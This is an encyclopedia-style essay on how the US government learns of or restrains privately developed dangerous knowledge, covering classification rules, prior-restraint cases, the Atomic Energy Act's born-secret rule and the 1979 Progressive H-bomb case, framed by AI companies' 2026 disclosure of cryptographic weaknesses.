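# Precedents for state oversight of privately developed dangerous knowledge

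## Private research, secrecy law and what governments can see

State oversight of privately developed dangerous knowledge means the laws, contracts and informal understandings through which a government finds out what private researchers have discovered, and sometimes keeps it from spreading. In the United States, someone who discovers something dangerous with private money generally may publish it and need not report it to the government. The main exceptions concern nuclear weapons, patents, codes and, since 2026, artificial intelligence.

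That rule came under strain in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They cited no law requiring these steps. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, announced the disclosures on December 2 with two other federal cybersecurity offices. The three offices said the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

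### Learning, delaying and forbidding

A government may have visibility, meaning it can learn what a private developer has found or built. It may be able to delay disclosure, for a week or for years, while officials assess the danger or engineers fix whatever the finding exposes. Or it may be able to forbid disclosure altogether. A government can easily have one of these powers without the others, though people often conflate them.

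Seeing private research is useful to a government even when it can't control that research. On the day of the announcement, the NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which it could do without any authority over the AI companies.

Research on uranium fission before America entered the Second World War is an older example, and a stranger one because the government could see the work but chose not to act. Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in February 1939 to withhold their results, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. The first attempt failed, partly because communication with the French group went badly and partly because the American scientists did not all agree. According to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*,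 a government committee on uranium discussed controls but had no interest in them. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists themselves impose whatever censorship they felt necessary.

By June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited circle. The papers would eventually appear under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for being first. The researchers and their journals arranged this delay themselves, without any government order.

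Secrecy may have mattered a good deal. The Americans withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But if they had measured correctly themselves, withholding the paper would have made very little difference. The same concern applies to the 2026 findings, which two companies reached independently.

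### Why classification does not reach private work

The obvious tool for keeping a dangerous finding quiet is the classification stamp, and in most private cases officials cannot use it. Ordinary American classification rests on presidential orders. The governing one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), under which an official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

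- The official has been given the authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories.
- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the expected damage. "Damage" makes the information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret.

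A newly found weakness in a widely used code would easily meet most of the order's conditions for classification. The eight categories include cryptology by name, along with scientific matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and an official could easily describe the damage that disclosure would cause. But the weakness would fail the condition about ownership and control if the people who found it were working for themselves. The order defines "information" as only knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which excludes a mathematician's private proof.

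Researchers with a formal tie to an agency have a duty to report. A contractor, licensee or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the agency with the relevant expertise, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The duty depends on the researcher's own belief that the material is sensitive. The order's penalties also apply to people with such ties. They include reprimand, suspension without pay and loss of access to classified material, which an independent researcher does not have.

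The law is less clear when a company briefs the government voluntarily. The agency can classify its own notes and analysis, which are government products, but it is harder to say whether it can classify the company's original files. The order does not define "control", and one could try to argue that a finding comes under government control once a copy sits in a government safe. That reading seems strained, because it would let an agency classify a stranger's work simply by getting hold of it.

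Officials may not classify basic scientific research information unless it is clearly related to national security. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a Reagan presidential directive, deals with federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results usually stay restricted. Much of the work at leading AI companies is proprietary, and the companies keep it from the government as well as from competitors for commercial reasons.

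Nuclear information is the main exception to the ordinary rules of classification. Quist explains that information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act makes a category called Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists, whoever created it.

### Stopping publication in court

Where classification does not apply, the government can still ask a judge for a prior restraint, which is an order not to publish. American courts are far more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication, for reasons that go back to a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet.

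In the autumn of 1927, *The Saturday Press* published nine issues accusing local officials of tolerating gangsters, or worse. Its main target was the police chief, and it also attacked Jews. The county attorney, also a target, sued under a state law that let courts shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. He won an order permanently barring the publishers from producing anything of the kind. Violating the order could bring a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail.

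In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not require a publisher to convince a judge that his charges were true and his motives good in order to keep publishing. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this requirement the essence of censorship. The officials he accused could still sue for libel. Hughes was drawing on an old English principle that people may publish what they like and then answer for it in court.

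Hughes also conceded that the protection has limits. Nobody would question, he wrote, that a government at war might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. The case did not depend on this point, since the *Press* had no such information to publish, but the example has endured. It describes a 

specific fact that an enemy can act on at once and that stops being dangerous when the ship reaches port.

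Forty years later the government tried to apply that exception to something much larger, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam now known as the Pentagon Papers. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had obtained the history, and the government asked the courts to stop them from printing it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the newspapers. They wrote in a short joint opinion that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against it, and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

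The six agreed on little beyond this. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment barred all such orders against the press. William Brennan would allow one only on proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea, though he left open whether courts could also block information that could set off a nuclear holocaust in peacetime. He required the same proof for a temporary order, so judges could not stop publication just to give themselves time to read the documents.

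Lawyers have most often used a sentence from Potter Stewart's opinion as the working test, though the joint opinion did not adopt it. Stewart voted to let the newspapers print because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ...". This standard is hard to meet. Stewart and Byron White, who joined his opinion, voted against the government even though Stewart was convinced that the executive branch was right about some of the documents and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage.

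A code-breaking method looks more like the troopship example than the Pentagon Papers did. An enemy could use a working attack, whereas the papers, as Douglas pointed out, were all history, none of it more recent than 1968. Some of the damage would also be irreparable, because replacing the encryption does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. But a government could have trouble showing that the harm was "immediate" if its own agencies had just announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A judge might also question what an order against publication would achieve, since Thurgood Marshall reminded his colleagues in 1971 that courts do not issue orders that accomplish nothing. The weaknesses, in Anthropic's words, "have always existed", and silencing one discoverer does not stop someone else from finding them.

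Marshall objected mainly to judges supplying a power that Congress had refused to grant. In 1917 Congress had considered letting the president prohibit publication of defense information and decided against it. White also limited his position to cases where Congress had passed no law authorizing the restraint. A government with such a law would therefore have a stronger argument than the one that lost in 1971, although the justices did not say that it would win.

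White also stressed that the government could still prosecute a publication it had no right to block. He pointed to section 798 of the federal criminal code, which punishes publishing material about codes and code-breaking. That section covers only *classified* information, however, so it has the same gap for private work as the executive order. Section 793(e) is broader and has no such limit, but it refers to people who have "unauthorized possession" of defense information, a phrase that poorly describes someone who worked out a theorem at home.

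The power to forbid publication is of little use unless the government hears about the manuscript in time. Justice White observed that prior restraint cases are rare because the material is normally out, and the damage done, before officials have any chance to act. In 1971 the newspapers had already started printing the Pentagon Papers.

### Codes, and what an AI company holds

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break these methods. The two are one discipline because nobody can prove most practical codes secure, so people come to trust a code after many capable attackers have failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own testing on these grounds. Oversight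 is difficult because a responsible test and the first stage of an attack can involve the same mathematics and differ in who hears about the result and how soon.

AI has changed who can do this work. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, hold several things that a state might want to see:

- **Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and suffice to run it. Anyone who copies them, and has the computers to run them, has the model.
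- **Training methods** are the data, code and know-how behind it. A rival who learned them could build something similar without stealing a single file.
- **Test results** show what a model can do, sometimes months before anyone outside the company has used it.
- **Discoveries** are what the models find, such as the weaknesses of 2026.

The law of prior restraint fits this list badly because it deals with people who want to publish. A company that keeps its weights and methods secret gives the government no manuscript to object to, but the danger can still arise through theft or the company's own use of the model. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the code-breaking research, and notes that the companies secure and police themselves. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly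 than the public knows, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the code-breaking work. If so, the government can see a good deal of the companies' work through means not found in any of the law above.

The arrangements that follow can be compared by what triggers notice to the government, who judges the danger, what happens to someone who refuses, and who can review the decision. Breit's committee saw papers because they were about fission, which is much easier to recognize than danger. Judges may know no mathematics, and an agency that breaks codes may itself want to exploit a broken one. The publishers of *The Saturday Press* faced jail, while a company that turns down an informal request may face no consequences or unwritten ones. The Supreme Court reviewed the case of the newspapers in 1971, and people authorized to hold classified information can challenge its status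 before an appeals panel, but a company that quietly agrees to a request has no order to appeal.

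## The Atomic Energy Act: nuclear information secret from the moment it exists

Congress has closed the gap in ordinary classification for one subject, the making of nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has made most information on this subject secret as soon as it is created, although government lawyers have doubted whether the law covers people who work with their own money and ideas.

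### From free dissemination to control

The bill that became the 1946 Act at first favored openness. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, had a section titled "Dissemination of Information". It left basic science free and allowed a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to restrict only "related technical information". Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the bill's history in a study appended to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations.

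Over nearly four months of hearings and closed sessions, the Senate committee gave up trying to separate the two. It also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April 1946 the section had become "Control of Information" and contained a new category called Restricted Data. The House was even more conservative, and the bill survived one crucial vote there by nine votes. President Truman signed it on August 1.

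The wartime bomb project had kept everything secret, and the Act continued the practice by making everything secret until someone released it. Hundreds of thousands of documents needed review before release, and more than a year passed before the Commission released any substantial amount. Even after it opened up mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology in August 1948, scientists could not do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

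By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gave industry more access to the information but kept Restricted Data nearly unchanged. The term covers all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
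- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The 1954 wording added weapon *design*, which the 1946 definition had not mentioned. Quist points out that the new Act also relaxed the test for release. Before 1954 the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Since then the test has been whether publication poses an "undue risk", which leaves officials more room for judgment.

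### Entering the category and leaving it

Quist explains that the statute lets officials release Restricted Data but gives them no power to designate it. A chemist working at home who finds a new way to enrich uranium may therefore have created Restricted Data before telling anyone. The main exception is work in areas the government has already released. K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that later findings in those areas were not born classified.

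In practice, officials still decide what stays classified as Restricted Data. The Energy Department inherited the Commission's classification powers in 1977, and its current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion or the economy. If the need for secrecy is in significant doubt, the director must not classify it.

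The director also starts from a list of presumptions, under which detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear materials are secret, while mathematics, theoretical physics and most civilian reactor technology are open.

This looks rather like ordinary classification with the default reversed. Under the statute, officials consider danger only when deciding whether to release data, but the rules also make it a condition for classifying data in the first place. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the rules, doubted that the Act gives officials that much discretion.

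The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the Energy Department to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever it finds can be published without undue risk. If the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can instead move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, but which military personnel can see with their ordinary clearances. A similar procedure, involving the director of national intelligence, covers information about other countries' nuclear programs.

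These decisions have no deadline. An early House version of the 1954 bill would have ended each item's secrecy after three years unless the Commission specifically found that it should continue, but Congress dropped the clause.

Restricted Data also stays classified after a leak, though the department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm or comment on what they see in the open literature, because a comment would reveal which of many published claims is accurate.

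Withholding research can also alert other countries to it. In 1940, scientists began withholding their fission papers to keep them from Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov searched American and British journals and found that the leading names in fission research had disappeared from them. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

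### Penalties and injunctions

The Act's main criminal provisions punish communicating Restricted Data, and for a private citizen the offense depends on state of mind. The most serious offense is disclosing the data with *intent* to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Under the 1954 Act, the maximum penalty for this was death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it. A lesser offense, which requires no hostile purpose, is disclosing the data with *reason to believe* it will be used in either way.

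People with authorized access have less protection. A government scientist or contractor who knowingly gives Restricted Data to someone without authorization breaks the law regardless of motive, although in 1980 the maximum fine was only $2,500.

Prosecutors did not think "reason to believe" would be easy to prove. Representative Paul McCloskey, who added his own views to the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, wrote that the Justice Department and the FBI, testifying in March 1980, held out little hope of convicting private citizens. McCloskey, a former prosecutor, agreed.

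The Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to block an action that the Commission, or now the department, believes will violate it. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justices Marshall and White stressed that Congress had never authorized the order the government wanted. But Congress had authorized such orders for nuclear information, and in 1979 the government relied on that authority to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

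### The argument over private research

The Commission and its staff seldom used the phrase "born classified", but Hewlett found that they relied on the idea throughout the Commission's existence, from 1946 to 1975. The Commission had little confidence in the legal basis for this. The definition covers "all data" and does not mention where the data comes from. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include atomic work outside the government's own project. But he admitted that applying the law to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed the letter to its overseers in Congress, who took no action.

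The Commission could avoid the question for more than a decade because it had contracts or agreements with the companies that handled Restricted Data. In 1955 it introduced access permits, which let a company see data with civilian uses if the company followed the Commission's security rules.

The question arose again in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges. These machines enrich uranium, and the Commission feared that they might do it cheaply in small plants that would be easy to hide. The Commission's staff proposed giving companies access to the government's centrifuge data if they shared all the technical data they produced and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty. This would have given the Commission a detailed view of those companies' work, but the staff noted that a firm with no interest in the government's data would have none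 of these obligations.

In April 1961 the Commission tried to close that loophole by extending the permit terms to centrifuge companies "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The extension made sense only if private centrifuge research was bound to produce Restricted Data, which the Commission implied but did not say.

By 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff wanted an explicit rule for Restricted Data generated by private companies. Some companies were developing devices that had no nuclear purpose but would help someone make weapons material. A draft regulation known as Part 26 would have required a permit to pass on such data. When the Commission showed the draft to the industry's trade association, the association objected that companies would have to reveal commercial secrets to get a permit, and that in the companies' experience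 the Commission did not always keep such secrets from competitors.

The Justice Department had a more basic objection. Its lawyer Wayne Barrett argued in 1965 that Congress would have explicitly mentioned so drastic a step. He pointed out that one of the Act's rule-making powers covered data that people *received* through an authorized activity, which seems to describe contractors and licensees rather than independent inventors. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, replied that one had to read the Act as a whole and remember the mood of 1946, when the public was anxious to protect "the secret of the bomb". Hewlett judged that Parks put the regulation in a better light but did not strictly refute Barrett.

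The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the wording of the definition "indeed fragile support" for such a large restriction on private people. It also argued that the rule would violate the First Amendment and that Congress had never considered private data, because important private research started only after the 1954 Act.

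This is mostly persuasive, but Hewlett's study contains evidence against it. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the Senate committee in 1946 that the Espionage Act did not cover military information "discovered or developed by private persons", so the senators had at least heard of the gap when they wrote a definition covering "all data". But one sentence from a witness can't settle what Congress intended, and if the senators meant to close the gap, it is odd that they never said so.

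The Commission's lawyers tried narrower definitions, but other staff complained that Restricted Data would escape through the loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for study again. The regulation never took effect.

### Requests, contracts and a signature

Without a regulation, the Commission relied on requests, and most were followed. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Quist recounts that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 finished copies. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with access permits to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four stopped. By then the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of private industry, so it had less to gain from letting the companies continue.

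KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, approached the Commission in late 1969. The company was exploring whether powerful lasers could heat small pellets of fuel until the atoms fused, which might one day produce energy but might also help someone design a hydrogen bomb. The Commission returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating contracts that paid a company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for controlling its data. The Commission's general counsel had earlier criticized this practice, arguing that a government should direct people rather than bargain with them.

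Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the company's fusion business, KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted it four years later. The patent office still refused the patent, because the Act rules out patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner, and in June 1980 an appeals court reversed the refusal because the pellets had other uses.

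Officials were less accommodating to writers. In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a report on a weapon's design in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it. The Energy Department later classified his paper. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became better known for a 1976 paper on designing an atomic bomb. McCloskey named nine people whose writings the government had classified, including Rotow but not Phillips. The list may not have been complete, but it does not support the idea that officials classified the Princeton paper.

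The department made a more formal decision on June 26, 2001, when the secretary of energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first such decision under 1998 regulations that required the secretary or deputy secretary to make it personally and in writing. The current Code of Federal Regulations keeps that requirement and forbids the two officials to delegate the decision. The department must also announce each such decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details.

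The secretary's signature is hard to reconcile with the statute. If private information is secret from the moment it exists, the secretary can only confirm that it is secret, and an inventor who knowingly published it the day before the signature might have broken the law. If the signature makes the information secret, then private Restricted Data is not born secret at all. The rules refer to classifying private information, which favors the second reading, but a regulation cannot override an act of Congress. The Department of Energy could also change the rules, and in 2026 it listed them among those to which it could lawfully attach a conditional expiry date.

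### What the government gets to see

KMS told the Commission about its lasers, the centrifuge companies had applied for permits, and Brueckner filed a patent application. In each case the government learned about private work because the people doing it came forward. The Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data, but the ban does not help officials find out who has discovered any.

In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations also concluded from the Energy Department's testimony that the government could not punish private citizens merely for possessing Restricted Data, or make them submit their work for clearance, even if they suspected it was Restricted Data. Under the current rules, the duty to send potentially sensitive writing for review falls on people who already have access to Restricted Data.

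One part of the Act does require private people to report. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing special nuclear material, or in using that material or atomic energy, must send the government a complete description unless they apply for a patent. The U.S. Code gives them 180 days from when they make the discovery or first have reason to believe it is useful in this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, the government must generally keep these reports confidential. If someone applies for a patent on nuclear work, the patent office must notify the department and give it access to the application. Congress wanted the Commission to stay "fully and currently aware of all technology in the field".

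On paper, this rule gives the government strong visibility into private work. It covers people with no government contract and no access to secrets, and it applies to useful discoveries generally, whether or not officials have judged them dangerous. The patent route did bring private work to the government's attention. In 1979, the department renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned applications.

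But the rule depends on inventors knowing about it and recognizing that it covers their work. Six months is also a long time if the inventor can publish in a day. And the words "invention or discovery" fit a new centrifuge much better than an article that assembles scattered facts about weapons, though the article may be just as sensitive.

Inventors who hope to sell an invention also have a reason to keep quiet about it. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that applying for a patent risks a secrecy order, and filing a report risks a finding that the invention is Restricted Data.

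Even a conscientious researcher may not know which rules apply. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the Commission's declassification division knew with certainty what was still secret. Under today's rules, agencies may share the department's classification guides only with people who have a need to know, even when the guides are not classified. This is sensible because an adversary could use a detailed list of nuclear secrets to work out what to look for. But it means outsiders must guess what is secret, and they can produce secret information by accident.

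### The dispute in 1980

The House Committee on Government Operations held hearings after the government's attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb article. It put off formal findings on atomic energy because it was still waiting for documents from the court case, but it criticized a "statutory and administrative patchwork" through which the Energy Department could claim virtually any intellectual property it noticed. It also warned that the Act could become "virtually unenforceable" if the Justice Department prosecuted nobody. In September 1980 the judge in the case announced that there would be no prosecutions.

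A more troubling complaint was that officials were using classification against their critics. In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn asking for an investigation of how the government was handling secrets in the case. The department classified their letter and kept it classified even after national publications had printed it in full. It released the letter on March 19, 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the subject. The current rules forbid officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or conceal errors, though the department is initially responsible for policing itself.

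At that hearing McCloskey suggested to Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, that the department's key weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true in this case", but denied that officials were deliberately trying to frighten scientists into silence. McCloskey thought the effect on government scientists was especially bad, because they could be prosecuted even if they had not intended to harm the country. He worried that this would drive the best scientists away from government work.

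The department argued that the born-secret rule was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. Government lawyers had argued in the 1979 case that the rule gave officials time to assess sensitive information before it spread. The department told the committee that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism" because judges had agreed to enforce it. It blamed the eventual publication of the hydrogen bomb material on "unfortunate factual developments" and said a major overhaul of enforcement could be counterproductive.

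The department won its orders in court, but they failed to keep the information secret, which was their purpose. The rule can give officials time only if they learn of a manuscript before its readers do and nobody else publishes the same information.

Critics had been proposing narrower versions of the rule since the 1950s. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers in 1953, wanted atomic data to be "born free" except in categories Congress listed, such as weapons, or where the Commission found a positive reason for secrecy. In 1956 an expert panel reporting to Congress recommended limiting the born-secret rule to weapons. The Commission objected that this would let the military decide which reactor technology stayed secret, a choice Congress had given to civilians.

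McCloskey's own bill would have excluded data already lawfully published and anything derived from it. It would also have punished private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Under the bill, someone who worked only from library books could have published without fear of prosecution. The definition in force today has no exception for published data or work derived from it.

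## United States v. The Progressive: the 1979 hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, was close to the kind of person McCloskey hoped to protect. He worked out the main ideas behind the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedias, factory tours and conversations. In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing his article. The judge knew of no earlier order like it in American history. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer who had been working on the same problem.

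### Encyclopedias, factory tours and a remark at Los Alamos

Morland wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. In a talk printed in the *Cardozo Law Review*, Morland (2005) recalls lecturing to anti-nuclear-power protesters in 1978. He wanted to show them a model bomb that he could open like a book, so he needed to know what was inside a real one. That January he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, offered an answer. When Morland checked the answer, he learned that Oak Ridge had the country's largest factory for hydrogen bomb components.

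Morland then looked up the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the weapon, had written one of the entries, but neither author had drawn the pictures, and the pictures did not match. Morland also interviewed five prominent experts. By his account, each either did not know the secret or did not want to help. One, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, said a colleague had once told him that he could work it out if he spent a year thinking about it. Another, the MIT political scientist George Rathjens, had for years challenged his graduate students to work it out, and none had succeeded.

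In the spring of 1978, *The Progressive* gave Morland an assignment and $500 for travel. He took the unclassified tours at six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb, and learned "everything about them except what they make".

In November, at Los Alamos, Morland was interviewing another veteran of the wartime project about something else. He showed the man one of the encyclopedia drawings and asked whether he could add any detail. The man's short remark supplied the missing piece, and Morland suddenly saw how the rest fitted together.

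The government never claimed that Morland had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen any. But besides reading published material, he had tested his guesses on people who had worked on nuclear weapons, and a brief correction from such a person can be more informative than another published source.

### How the government found out

Morland sent his drawing and manuscript to Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, in January 1979. Day showed drafts to outside reviewers, and one draft reached Rathjens, who urged the magazine not to publish and then sent the material to Washington.

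The judge's findings in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, record that the magazine also sent a copy of the article to the Energy Department's offices in Germantown, Maryland. It arrived on February 27 with a letter from Day asking officials to check its technical accuracy. The department therefore had two sources, an alarmed professor and the publisher, and had not needed an investigation to find either.

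When Morland learned that the drawings had gone to Washington, Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, promised to challenge any censorship up to the Supreme Court and to defy the Court if they lost. They told him it would make a great test case. Morland wanted to challenge the constitutionality of the Atomic Energy Act.

Department officials soon concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, the nuclear information that the Act makes secret by definition. On March 1 the department's general counsel called the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defense programs, met them and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so the rest could appear. On March 7 The Progressive's lawyer replied that the magazine would print the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

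The government sued on March 8. The federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, and Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee took over the case. On March 9, ten days after the draft reached Germantown, Warren issued a temporary restraining order.

Many journalists thought the magazine had chosen a poor case to fight. *The Washington Post*, which had defeated the government in the Pentagon Papers case, advised *The Progressive* not to publish. Morland later wrote that early observers thought the government could not lose.

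### Scientists on both sides

Warren heard the lawyers argue on March 26 but did not hear live testimony. The experts submitted sworn written statements, many of them sealed. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the sealed material. Morland and the editors refused clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could write, so their lawyers could not tell them part of the case against them.

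The most impressive scientist supporting the government's case was Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. The Atomic Energy Commission had cut his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe swore that the design ideas in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and he did not believe that scientists outside the government weapons programs knew them.

Theodore Postol, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, stated under oath for the defense that a competent physicist could derive what Morland had written from Teller's encyclopedia entry. He also drew on one of Bethe's published articles. The magazine printed statements from both sides in its May issue, under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One scientist said he could derive everything in the article from well-known physical principles. Another replied that the published material did not *compel*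 anyone to derive all the principles in the manuscript.

Both statements could easily be true. The path to the answer may seem obvious to a physicist who already knows it, while someone who doesn't sees many possible paths. The experience of Rathjens's students suggests that the puzzle was hard. Still, Morland's work is evidence that a determined person with a few undergraduate science courses could get a long way in about a year, and a government with a weapons program could assign more qualified people to it.

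Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, later became a witness for the defense. Morland calls him its star witness in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder had already been pressing the government to declassify some of the physics because it was useful for civilian fusion research.

Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would only add more opinions. He wrote that many intelligent and patriotic people could hold opposite views on the case. This was fair, but without a panel he had to choose between physicists based on their written statements, without seeing anyone cross-examine them.

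Warren was reluctant to use his power. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, had urged both sides to settle. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint five mediators: two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge to lead them. All five would need clearances and would report within ten days on what the magazine should delete.

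The plan would have given the technical questions to people who understood them. But Warren had said that he would issue the injunction if the talks failed, so the magazine would have been bargaining from a weak position. The editors refused, and their lawyer told the court that their First Amendment rights were not negotiable, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren said he was disappointed. He granted the preliminary injunction that day and signed his formal findings on March 28.

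### Why Warren ruled for the government

A preliminary injunction preserves the status quo until a full trial. To get one, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that irreparable harm would follow without the order. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. Because the order would be a prior restraint, he started from the heavy presumption against such restraints that the Supreme Court had applied in the Pentagon Papers case.

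Warren gave three reasons why the magazine's case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, while Morland had described a current weapon. In 1971 the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. Congress had also passed a law covering the kind of information in Morland's article, which Warren called the "most vital" difference.

The second reason misdescribes the earlier case. Justices Stewart and White had voted for the newspapers even though both expected publication to do real damage. The third reason is much stronger, because White had left open whether courts could block publication if Congress authorized it.

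The magazine replied that White had asked for an *express* and *appropriately limited* authorization. The Act bans communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but does not mention publication. Warren held, with one sentence of explanation, that those words include magazine publication.

Legal scholarship partly supported each side. In a 1973 *Columbia Law Review* article, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt had studied similar language in the espionage laws. They concluded that "communication" should include publication, because the ban would hardly work otherwise. But they found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act's long legislative history to show that Congress had thought about publication. The House Committee on Government Operations found only one earlier case under this part of the Act, and it involved espionage.

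Warren relied on the statute, but he also concluded that the danger would justify an injunction even if Congress had passed no law. This made his ruling broader than it needed to be and harder to reconcile with the 1971 decision.

#### A mistake either way

Warren's opinion centers on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he wrote, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Annihilation would be irreversible and would leave no one to exercise freedom of the press.

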